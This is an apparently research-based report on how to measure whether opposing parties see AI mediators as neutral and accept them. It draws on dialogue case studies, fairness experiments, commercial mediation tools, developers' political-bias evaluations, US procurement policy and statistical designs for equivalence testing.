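| The AI works better in the other side's language | Everyone could use their own language, and native speakers chose between versions of the drafting system without knowing how each worked |
| The larger side will outvote the others | The final scores gave each side equal influence, whatever its numbers |
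| The organisers or the AI invented the agreement | Everyone voted on the final wording, and anyone with the votes could reproduce the count |
| Honest answers could put people in danger | Participants stayed anonymous |

Few of these safeguards required anyone to understand how a language model works. A participant who distrusted the AI, or knew nothing about it, could still read a sentence in Hebrew or Arabic and vote against it. The organisers did tell participants about the tools they used, for example that Google Translate was translating their statements during the live dialogue.

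However, a final vote can only remove statements that the AI got wrong, not restore ones it left out. If the model had dropped a demand while condensing the selected answers, the native speakers might have noticed, but most voters would not have. If the algorithm had wrongly estimated that one side disliked an answer, that answer might never have reached the model. To guard against omissions, participants would need to see the rejected material too, or be able to put a missing statement back on the ballot.

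The joint reviews also required participants to trust the people who represented their side. This may have been easy for members of a network of peacebuilders. In a dispute where each side is divided, as Israelis were between hawks and doves in the experiments on reactive devaluation, a review by one faction might not reassure the other.

### The result and its limits

Around 120 people took part in the joint dialogue. They approved five demands to world leaders, each with the agreement of at least 90 percent of every side, and five messages to people in the region, each with at least 84 percent.

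Voters also ranked the demands. A demand earned one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. The organisers averaged the points within each side and then across the three sides. "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" scored 0.88, and no other demand scored above 0.33. Voters who did not rank the ceasefire demand first could give it at most half a point, so at least about three-quarters of voters must have ranked it first, counting each side equally.

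Konya and colleagues acknowledge that bridging methods tend to favour bland statements, because it is easier to agree on an abstraction than on a plan. The message that everyone must condemn violence and promote human dignity won at least 93 percent agreement on every side, but it commits people to little. The process also produced a more pointed statement, a call to demand an end to the occupation and to settlement expansion, which had the lowest score, 84 percent.

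This is strong evidence of joint acceptance at the result stage, because it comes from people on every side of a real war. But the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, so their votes are weak evidence of how other Israelis and Palestinians would have voted. The AI's contribution is also unclear, because there was no control group and the same people might have approved similar demands drafted by a human. For this reason, Konya and colleagues call their work a case study rather than research. They also don't report whether participants thought the AI was neutral, and a vote for a ceasefire doesn't show what the voter thought of the AI that edited the demand's wording.

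The model also never acted alone, since people wrote the questions, checked the drafts and made the final choice. Its clear contribution was speed. It helped cut drafting, which can take months, to a few hours, and that made it practical to run four rounds of dialogue in four months.

### Seeing the experiences behind an unwelcome decision

The peacebuilders could vote down a statement they disliked, but people on the losing side of a collective decision have to live with it. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept the decision "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether people accept a decision more readily when they can see the experiences behind other people's views.

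In an experiment, 181 Americans voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for hiring domestically. After each vote, participants learned that the group had decided against them, whichever way they had voted.

The experiment had a two-by-two design. About half the participants had earlier spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half of each group then explored a visual display before seeing each decision. The display showed interviewees as avatars, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Clicking an avatar opened a short biography, with extracts and recordings from that person's interview. Viewers had to open one profile each from people with low, medium and high predicted support. Participants who didn't get the display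 voted and then saw only the decision, with a brief justification.

| Effect of the display on people the AI had not interviewed | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Understanding of how the group reached the decision | 0.77 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 (p = .06) |
| Feeling that their own input mattered | 0.29 (p = .06) |

The display didn't measurably change people's support for the policies, so the gain in trust can't have come from persuading them. In follow-up interviews, several participants said hearing a voice made the other person's reasons easier to understand, even where they still disagreed.

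The estimated gain in trust was 0.53 standard deviations lower for people the AI had interviewed, which leaves a gain of about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees had invested more in the process and so reacted worse to losing. Recruitment may also explain the difference, because the people without interviews were recruited separately, a week later. If the first explanation is right, it matters for mediation, where every party tells the mediator their story before seeing any result. The interview did make people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations.

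The method also shows a danger in this kind of openness. Fulay and colleagues fixed the decisions in advance so that everyone lost, then gave each viewer a set of profiles whose average predicted support matched the decision. The recordings were genuine but not a fair sample. One participant who suspected that the figures were invented came to trust the display after hearing their own recording in it. The display therefore increased trust in a decision that no real vote had produced. A party who can inspect the evidence for a mediator's summary can confirm that somebody said those words, but also needs a way to check what the mediator left out.

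The experiment doesn't show whether explaining an algorithm makes people accept it. The display let people see what others had said, but not how the model turned an interview into a prediction. Every participant read that an AI had generated the proposals, so disclosure didn't vary either. Fulay and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of the voices from that of the biographies or the spread of opinion. Some participants wanted to know more about the AI. One asked how it was programmed and what biases it had, and another wanted to check its summaries against the transcripts. Nobody tested whether answering them would have increased their trust.

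The results pool supporters and opponents of each proposal, so they show that losers in general trusted the decision more, but not that this held on both sides of any one issue.

### Explaining an algorithm and letting people change its result

No published experiment appears to have varied how fully a language model explains its mediation to opposing sides. Hale and Gratch, for example, did not compare an explained AI mediator with an unexplained one.

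The closest test used an older kind of algorithm. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) had 71 people in 23 groups share out snacks and drinks with Spliddit, a website that divides goods according to mathematical rules of fairness. Participants first gave each item points to show how much they wanted it. They rated the fairness of the division when they first saw it, after an explanation, and after they had a chance to change it. The explanation covered the algorithm's rules and then showed a table of everyone's points and items.

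In interviews, participants said that knowing the rules had not been enough to make them trust the algorithm or consider the result fair. The table had more influence, making the division seem fairer to some and less fair to others. One participant had wondered whether she received so many items because she was a woman, and learned from the table that the other person had wanted only a few kinds. Others thought the division less fair after discovering that someone in their group had done much worse than they had.

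An explanation can also reveal a disagreement about what fairness means. Spliddit multiplies the points each person's share is worth to them and chooses the division with the highest product. Suppose one division gives three people items they value at 600, 600 and 300 points, and another gives them items they value at 480, 480 and 450. The products are 108 million and about 104 million, so the algorithm chooses the first division, although the second is more equal. One participant understood the rule but objected to it for roughly this reason, so a clearer explanation would not have helped.

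Letting people change the result worked better. Groups thought the division was fair once they could adjust it, although only 22 percent changed anything. Some participants tried other divisions and found none better, while others valued hearing why people wanted particular items. But this stage always came last and included a face-to-face discussion, so the improvement may have come partly from talking. The groups were also cooperative and had only snacks at stake.

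Numbers in an explanation can discourage people from using the control they have. In one group, two people agreed that one would give the other an item, but they left the division as it was after a third pointed out that the change would sharply reduce the giver's total. Some participants also blamed themselves for an unsatisfactory result because they had entered the points. A disputant who sees their own words beside a poor summary might likewise think they had explained themselves badly, when the AI had misread them.

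Research on algorithmic decisions about people also separates explanation from control. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), explanations made people feel better informed, while the ability to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight helped. By contrast, *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) found that people rated government decision procedures as fairest when an algorithm assisted a heavily involved human and least fair when the algorithm decided alone.

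A party in mediation can already refuse to sign, but that rejects the whole text even if they object to only one sentence. A right to correct the summary before the other side reads it would probably be more useful, and it would let the mediator fix errors before they cause a quarrel.

The parties may also want to see what the AI tells the other side. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared an AI facilitator that wrote to the whole group with one that messaged members individually. Participants rated the group-wide facilitator higher on nearly every question. Some who had received private messages disliked that the AI "had different responses for every group member". These groups were making a joint decision, so members had less need for secrecy than disputants, who may not want the other side to know what they would settle for. A mediator could still talk to each party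 privately and share only what that party approves.

### Services in use

Adri, an AI mediator sold by Dyspute.ai, works partly in this way. It is meant for small disputes, such as a withheld deposit or a missing refund. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) describes how Adri questions each party in a private chat and writes a summary that the party can revise before the other side receives it. Adri then proposes a settlement, which the parties can reject. In Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, the company's founder, Renee Jackson, says that each party can see how the other voted on a proposal but not the private comments it gave Adri.

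The first version, released in March 2025, involved no human. According to Jackson, many testers said they would feel more comfortable with a person involved. The company rebuilt the system and now sells it to mediators, who can read everything, including the private comments, and step in when they choose. The testers' preference fits Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's finding, but this is the seller's account and includes no figures. Jackson also says that pilot projects are only beginning to produce data on real cases, and that courts are unlikely to be the first to adopt such systems.

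An older system, the Canadian negotiation tool Smartsettle ONE, has settled at least one court case. In 2019 two parties used it to resolve a claim for about £2,000 in unpaid fees, after a mediator introduced them to it. Legal Futures' *Robot mediator settles first ever court case* reports that they reached agreement in less than an hour, after three months of dispute in England's online claims system. *Robot Mediator Settles Court Case for the First Time* (Bailey, 2019) explains that each side makes offers in private and that the algorithm rewards a party for moving quickly toward the range where they can settle. Both sides accepted the result, but the story comes from the mediator who recommended the tool, and one success doesn't show how often other parties would agree to use it.

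Most courts are still experimenting with AI, according to the review by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy. No court or private dispute service appears to have published figures on how often both parties accept an AI mediator. Courts do collect similar information about settlement talks led by people. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Alternative Dispute Resolution FY 2026* gives survey results from settlement conferences that temporary judges in Arizona ran in civil, family and probate cases. Participants said whether the judge was fair and impartial, whether the process was helpful and whether they had felt free of pressure to settle. Between 88 and 100 percent of responses were favourable, depending on the question and type of case.

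A service that uses an AI mediator could ask the same questions, but it would need to pair the two parties' answers in each dispute. If 90 percent of claimants and 90 percent of defendants called the mediator fair, the share of disputes in which both parties called it fair could be from 80 to 90 percent.

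## How to measure perceived neutrality

A court that paired the two parties' answers would still have to decide what to ask them. A person can call a mediator fair but not want to use it again, and neither answer shows whether the mediator actually treated both sides alike.

### What each kind of measure misses

The simplest method is to ask people directly. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked participants who had talked to ChatGPT about economics whether the chatbot was relatively neutral or had a strong or weak bias to the left or right. They then used each participant's party to work out whether that person saw the chatbot as biased against their side.

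The question is quick and records the direction of perceived bias. But it is about ChatGPT in general, so the answers may reflect what people had heard about the product as well as the conversation they had just finished. The researchers also left "don't know" answers out of this analysis. Those answers matter in mediation because a party who can't tell whether the mediator is biased may be easier to alarm than one who is sure it is neutral. Left and right are also the wrong labels for many disputes. In the quarrel over the bus lane, it would be more useful to ask whether the mediator favoured the shopkeepers or the passengers.

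The timing of the question also affects the answer. A party who has just seen disappointing terms may call the mediator biased because of them. An evaluator can ask before and after the parties see the terms to measure how much the terms affected their judgement.

Procedural justice scales measure how people feel they were treated instead of whether they perceived bias. The German survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch used a similar scale, which combined five statements on matters such as voice, trust and room for diverse views into a single index. Such an index can hide perceived bias, because someone may trust an efficient process while suspecting that it slightly favours their opponents. In a mediation with private sessions, a party may also feel well treated without knowing that the other side was treated better.

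With paired comparison, the method Westwood and colleagues used, people don't have to put a number on slant. It suits a developer choosing between two versions of a prompt. But it mainly produces a ranking, and one side may still refuse to sign the better of two drafts. It is also hard to apply to a live session, because people don't go through the same dispute twice.

Parties' actions often show whether they consider a mediator neutral more reliably than their statements do, because refusing a mediator or walking out has consequences for them. But a party may walk out because their lawyer expects to win at trial, or stay because a judge ordered them to attend. Choosing the same mediator again is better evidence if the party has a real alternative. If the AI is free and a human mediator costs $300 an hour, a party may return to an AI they distrust.

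Activity during a session is even harder to interpret. The strongest warning about ChatGPT's bias led people to write more, so a developer who counted words as a sign of engagement could have mistaken suspicion for enthusiasm. DiGiuseppe and Robison could tell the difference only because they also measured how argumentative people were. Even that measure can't show whether people argued because they distrusted the AI or because they expected it to listen.

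An evaluation therefore needs at least one direct rating of bias and one real choice, both recorded for each side.

### Separating a lean from shared hostility

Suppose each side rates the mediator from −3 ("it favours them") to +3 ("it favours us"), with 0 meaning that it favours neither. Side A's average is a and side B's is b. Two simple scores, which are an illustration and not a published scale, separate two kinds of complaint:

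agreed lean toward side A = (a − b) / 2

shared hostility = −(a + b) / 2

| Side A's average | Side B's average | Lean toward A | Shared hostility | What the sides think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Each thinks the mediator favours the other |
| +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | Both think the mediator favours A |
| +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | Each thinks the mediator favours it |

Hostility and lean need different remedies because changing the text affects only lean. Suppose a developer rewrites a draft to be kinder to side B, raising B's rating by 0.4 and lowering A's by 0.4. In the second row, A's and B's ratings become +0.2 and −0.2, and the lean falls from 0.6 to 0.2. In the first row, they become −1.2 and −0.4, so hostility stays at 0.8 and the draft now leans 0.4 toward B.

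When both sides agree that the mediator favors one of them, the developer should look for the cause in the mediator itself, such as the wording of its summaries or the model it runs on. When each side says it favors the other, changing the procedure is more likely to help. The mediator could let each party correct the summary of its views, or show each party how it had challenged the other, though neither is certain to work.

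The Stanford students' ratings of the Beirut coverage show almost entirely shared hostility. On a scale that ran four points either way from "fair", pro-Israeli students rated the coverage an average of 2.1 points toward favouring the Arab side, and pro-Arab students rated it 1.7 points toward favouring the Israeli side. Shared hostility is the average of the two, 1.9, and the lean is half their difference, 0.2 toward the Arab side. The ratings in Westwood and colleagues' study mostly show a lean, because Democrats and Republicans both placed the models on the left.

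The result in the third row of the table can mean that the mediator succeeded, or that it privately agreed with everyone. An evaluator who finds negative hostility should read the private sessions before treating it as success.

These scores measure beliefs, so two sides can agree on a lean that doesn't exist, for instance because both have read that the mediator's maker donates to one party. Averages also hide disagreement within a side. If half of side A rates the mediator +3 and half rates it −3, a is 0, even though nobody on that side thinks the mediator is neutral.

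Acceptance should also be measured separately for each side, because a settlement needs both parties. A mediator accepted by 80 percent of one side and 40 percent of the other has the same average acceptance as one accepted by 60 percent of each side. But if the two parties decide independently, both will accept the first mediator in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 percent of disputes and the second in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent.

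That gap is small, but the two parties' decisions are unlikely to be independent, because a session that goes well tends to please both. The gap widens as their decisions coincide more often. Joint acceptance can reach at most 40 percent for the first mediator and 60 percent for the second. When the sides are large groups, the second mediator also scores higher on max-min agreement, by 60 percent to 40.

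### Exchanging the parties

Ratings can't establish whether a mediator is actually impartial, but a tester can check this by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the mediator's behaviour changes.

Suppose a model suggests that the couple in the carpet case pay $300 of the disputed $500, but suggests $200 after the tester swaps the parties' names. Only the names changed, so they may have caused the $100 difference. The difference may also be chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The tester therefore needs to run each version many times, and test many disputes, before calling the difference a bias.

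Besides comparing the amount of money, the tester can count how many of each party's claims the model questions and how many it repeats in its summary. These counts would have revealed the uneven questioning in Michigan.

Swapping the parties' names can't reveal a bias toward one kind of claim. A model that always sided with contractors against customers would pass this test, because the contractor's claim stays the same under either name. To detect this bias, the tester has to swap the positions instead of the names, which in politics usually means asking the model to do the same task for each side.

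Opposed positions are rarely exact mirror images, though. If tax records show that sales rose by 3 percent after the bus lane opened, a model asked to argue first that sales rose and then that they fell should not find equally strong evidence for both. A test that required equal evidence would penalise the model for being accurate. Exchanging positions works best for questions about values, or for disputes built to give each side equally good evidence.

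### The developers' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this kind that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly in American politics. The two prompts in each pair make matching requests from opposed viewpoints, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The tasks include persuasive essays, analysis, stories and jokes.

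Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then graded the answers. It scored even-handedness by how similar the answers for each side were in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. It separately recorded whether each answer acknowledged the opposing view and whether the tested model refused the request.

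| Model (November 2025) | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Models that scored as even-handed often gave only one side in each answer. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its answers, the highest share of any model, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35 percent. Leaving out opposing views is reasonable when someone has asked for a persuasive essay, but a mediator's summary has to represent both sides in one text. A high even-handedness score therefore suggests that a model would help each party put its case equally well, but it is weaker evidence that the model would write a fair joint statement.

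The scores also depend on how the models were set up. Anthropic ran its own models with the instructions from its consumer app, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and it reports that these instructions can noticeably affect even-handedness. A court that built a mediator on Claude would write its own instructions, so it would need to rerun the test. It would also need to test longer conversations, because the current test grades a single reply to a short prompt.

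Anthropic has since reported improvements. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. In October the company reported an even-handedness score of 99 percent for Opus 5.5 and its two smaller versions. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, reports in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that it did not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that score.

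The site also tested 36 mirror-image pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic found the two smaller models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. This is encouraging but can't confirm the 99 percent figure, because the test was designed differently and even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 90 percent.

OpenAI's test starts from how people phrase their questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with five versions of each: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged in each direction. On immigration, the charged liberal version asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one asserts that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

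- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to engage without good reason

OpenAI's bias evaluation scores answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above zero.

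OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal prompts affected them more than charged conservative ones. In a dispute, an angry party on the left might influence the mediator's wording more than an equally angry party on the right. A tester could check this by swapping the parties' tone while keeping their claims the same.

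OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because few people ask ChatGPT slanted political questions, so it is a poor guide to how often the model would show bias if it were used all day in political disputes.

### Whether both sides agreed with the graders

Neither company appears to have checked its scores against separate ratings from people on each political side. Anthropic came closest when it compared different graders. On whether a pair was even-handed, GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 92 percent of the time, and Opus 4.1 agreed with it 94 percent of the time. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was only 85 percent. Anthropic concludes that models grade more consistently than people, which is true but doesn't make them more accurate. If conservatives and liberals disagree about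 what even-handed means, some of the human inconsistency reflects that disagreement, which a mediator needs to know about. Anthropic doesn't report the human graders' politics.

The model graders also disagreed about whether a pair of answers is even-handed when one is polite and neutral but does not do what the user asked. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in a further check on 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes called such pairs even-handed. A party whose request got the polite, neutral answer while the other side got a full argument would probably disagree.

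OpenAI refined its grader against its own reference answers. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* reports that the company also held feedback sessions with users and civil-society groups across the political spectrum. Such sessions can reveal complaints that a developer hadn't thought of, but they don't show whether both sides see a high-scoring answer as fair.

In a rough comparison, scores on Anthropic's paired-prompt test only partly match readers' judgements. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, and readers in Westwood and colleagues' study also thought it close to neutral. Grok 4 scored 96 percent, but readers in a later wave of that study judged Grok the most left-leaning of five major models. Both results could be right, because a model can help each side equally when asked and still lean one way when it answers a neutral question. A mediator's good score on paired prompts therefore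 can't replace ratings by the parties.

A developer could check its grader directly, at low cost, by asking people on both sides of each issue to rate a few hundred answers that the grader has already scored. The grader would be useful for mediation if its scores predicted the rating from the less satisfied side. If they predicted only the average rating, the grader could give a high score to a text that one side loved and the other rejected.

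### What the US government asks for

President Trump's order against "woke AI" requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

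The memo requires agencies to request at least four things from vendors: an acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Bias test results are on a longer list of items that an agency may request if it thinks it needs them, so not every vendor has to measure political bias. The list gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example method, but the memo sets no passing score and doesn't specify who should judge the answers. It suggests that agencies may want more documentation for models that deal with the public, which would include most mediators.

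The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has since written its own contract clause. EPIC, a privacy group, and its coalition partners objected to an earlier draft. They argued that because the draft left the principles undefined, the government could judge compliance by its own benchmarks, and an administration could use this to press developers to change their models.

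The final version of GSA's AI contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as an interim policy with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs.

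But the government keeps the right to run automated assessments for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, so the coalition's worry about benchmarks still has some force. As with the developers' tests, a model can pass an automated assessment without satisfying both sides. And when the government is a party to the dispute, as when an agency is in conflict with its employees, the government's testing may not reassure the other side.

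### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these tests shows whether impartial treatment, an explanation or the mediator's identity increases acceptance most. An experiment could vary all three at once in live disputes between people who really disagree.

Researchers could test a deliberately biased mediator by pairing a supporter of gun control with an opponent and giving the two $100 to divide between organisations on opposite sides of the issue. An AI mediator would hear both people privately and propose a division and a joint statement. If either person rejected the proposal, neither organisation would get anything. Researchers should not try a biased mediator on a custody case or an unpaid debt, but here the stakes are modest, and each person still has a conviction to defend. The researchers would warn participants that the mediator might be biased and tell them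 afterwards whether it was.

The experiment would cross three factors, which makes eight conditions:

- **Tilt.** The mediator either treats both people alike or questions one of them harder and proposes giving that person's cause less. Chance decides which side it disfavours, and a swap test beforehand confirms that the tilt is real.
- **Explanation.** Both people read either a true account of how the mediator reached its proposal, including what it left out, or a text of the same length about something else.
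- **Identity cue.** Both people learn either nothing about the mediator's maker or a true fact that links the maker to one political side.

Both people must see the same cue so that researchers can also measure how the supposedly favoured side reacts, which was not possible with the warnings about ChatGPT.

Each view of acceptance then makes a testable prediction. If impartiality matters most, tilt will lower joint acceptance whatever people know about the maker. If identity matters most, the cue about the maker will have more effect than the tilt, probably at entry. If transparency matters, the explanation should raise joint acceptance of the fair mediator. An honest explanation should also expose the tilt in a tilted mediator, so if it makes people more willing to accept that mediator, it is reassuring them without informing them.

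The researchers would record acceptance at four points. Participants would learn who made the mediator and then decide whether to begin. Those who began could leave at any time. They would rate how much the mediator favored either side, once before seeing the proposal and once after. Each participant would accept or reject the proposal without knowing the other person's decision. For a second task, they would choose between the same mediator, a human mediator and no mediator.

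Researchers must count pairs that refuse to begin as pairs that did not accept the mediator. If they analysed only the pairs that finished, a cue that drove away the most suspicious people could seem to make the mediator more acceptable.

### Counting pairs

Joint acceptance is one yes or no for each pair, so the sample size is the number of pairs. To detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent, with an 80 percent chance of finding it if it is real and the usual 5 percent significance level, the standard formula gives

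n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385 pairs in each condition.

That is 770 people in each condition. Treating them as 770 independent observations would overstate the evidence even for individual ratings, because two people in the same session tend to give similar answers. If their answers correlate at 0.4, 770 people provide about as much information as 770 / 1.4 = 550 people who were each in a different session.

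Crossing the factors lets researchers use the same pairs to estimate the overall effects of tilt, the explanation and the cue. To estimate the effect of tilt, they compare all the pairs with a tilted mediator to all those with a fair one, regardless of the other factors. About 770 pairs in total are enough for that comparison.

Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another requires many more pairs than testing their overall effects. If an explanation raised joint acceptance by 10 points more for a fair mediator than for a tilted one, researchers would need about 3,100 pairs to detect the difference reliably. By comparison, Hale and Gratch's jersey experiment had 164 disputes across three conditions. A team that can recruit only 770 pairs should say in advance that it is testing the overall effects.

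### Why finding no difference does not show neutrality

Developers will want to report that the two sides judged their mediator equally fair, and they can make that result more likely by keeping the study small. Suppose that in 50 disputes, 70 percent of side A and 58 percent of side B accept the mediator. If we treat the answers as independent for simplicity, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −7 to +31 points. The interval includes zero, so the gap is not statistically significant, but the interval also includes a gap of 31 points, which would be a serious failure.

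The same caution applies to published results. The difference between Democrats and Republicans in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was not significant (p = .40), but that doesn't prove the warning affected both parties equally.

An equivalence test requires researchers to show that the two sides' acceptance is about equal. They first choose the largest gap they would ignore, say 10 points. They then test two claims, that side A's acceptance is at least 10 points higher and that side B's is. They conclude that the gap is small enough only if the data reject both claims. In practice, they check that the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −10 and +10 points.

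The study of 50 disputes fails because its 90 percent interval runs from about −4 to +28 points. A study of 1,000 disputes with acceptance rates of 61 and 59 percent would pass, because its interval would run from about −2 to +6 points. If true acceptance is 60 percent on both sides, researchers need about 410 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of passing with a margin of 10 points, and four times as many with a margin of 5.

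Developers must set the margin, meaning the largest acceptable gap in acceptance between the two sides, before they see the data, because a developer who has already seen a gap of 9 points will tend to think 10 is a reasonable limit. The parties, or organisations that speak for each side, should help set the margin because it depends on how much unequal acceptance the people in the dispute will tolerate, which can't be determined statistically.

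A mediator that both sides dislike equally can also pass a neutrality test. If 20 percent of each side accept it, the gap in acceptance is zero, and if both sides rate it −2, the lean score is also 0. An evaluator should therefore require a minimum level of acceptance on each side as well as a small gap, and should report shared hostility alongside the lean score.
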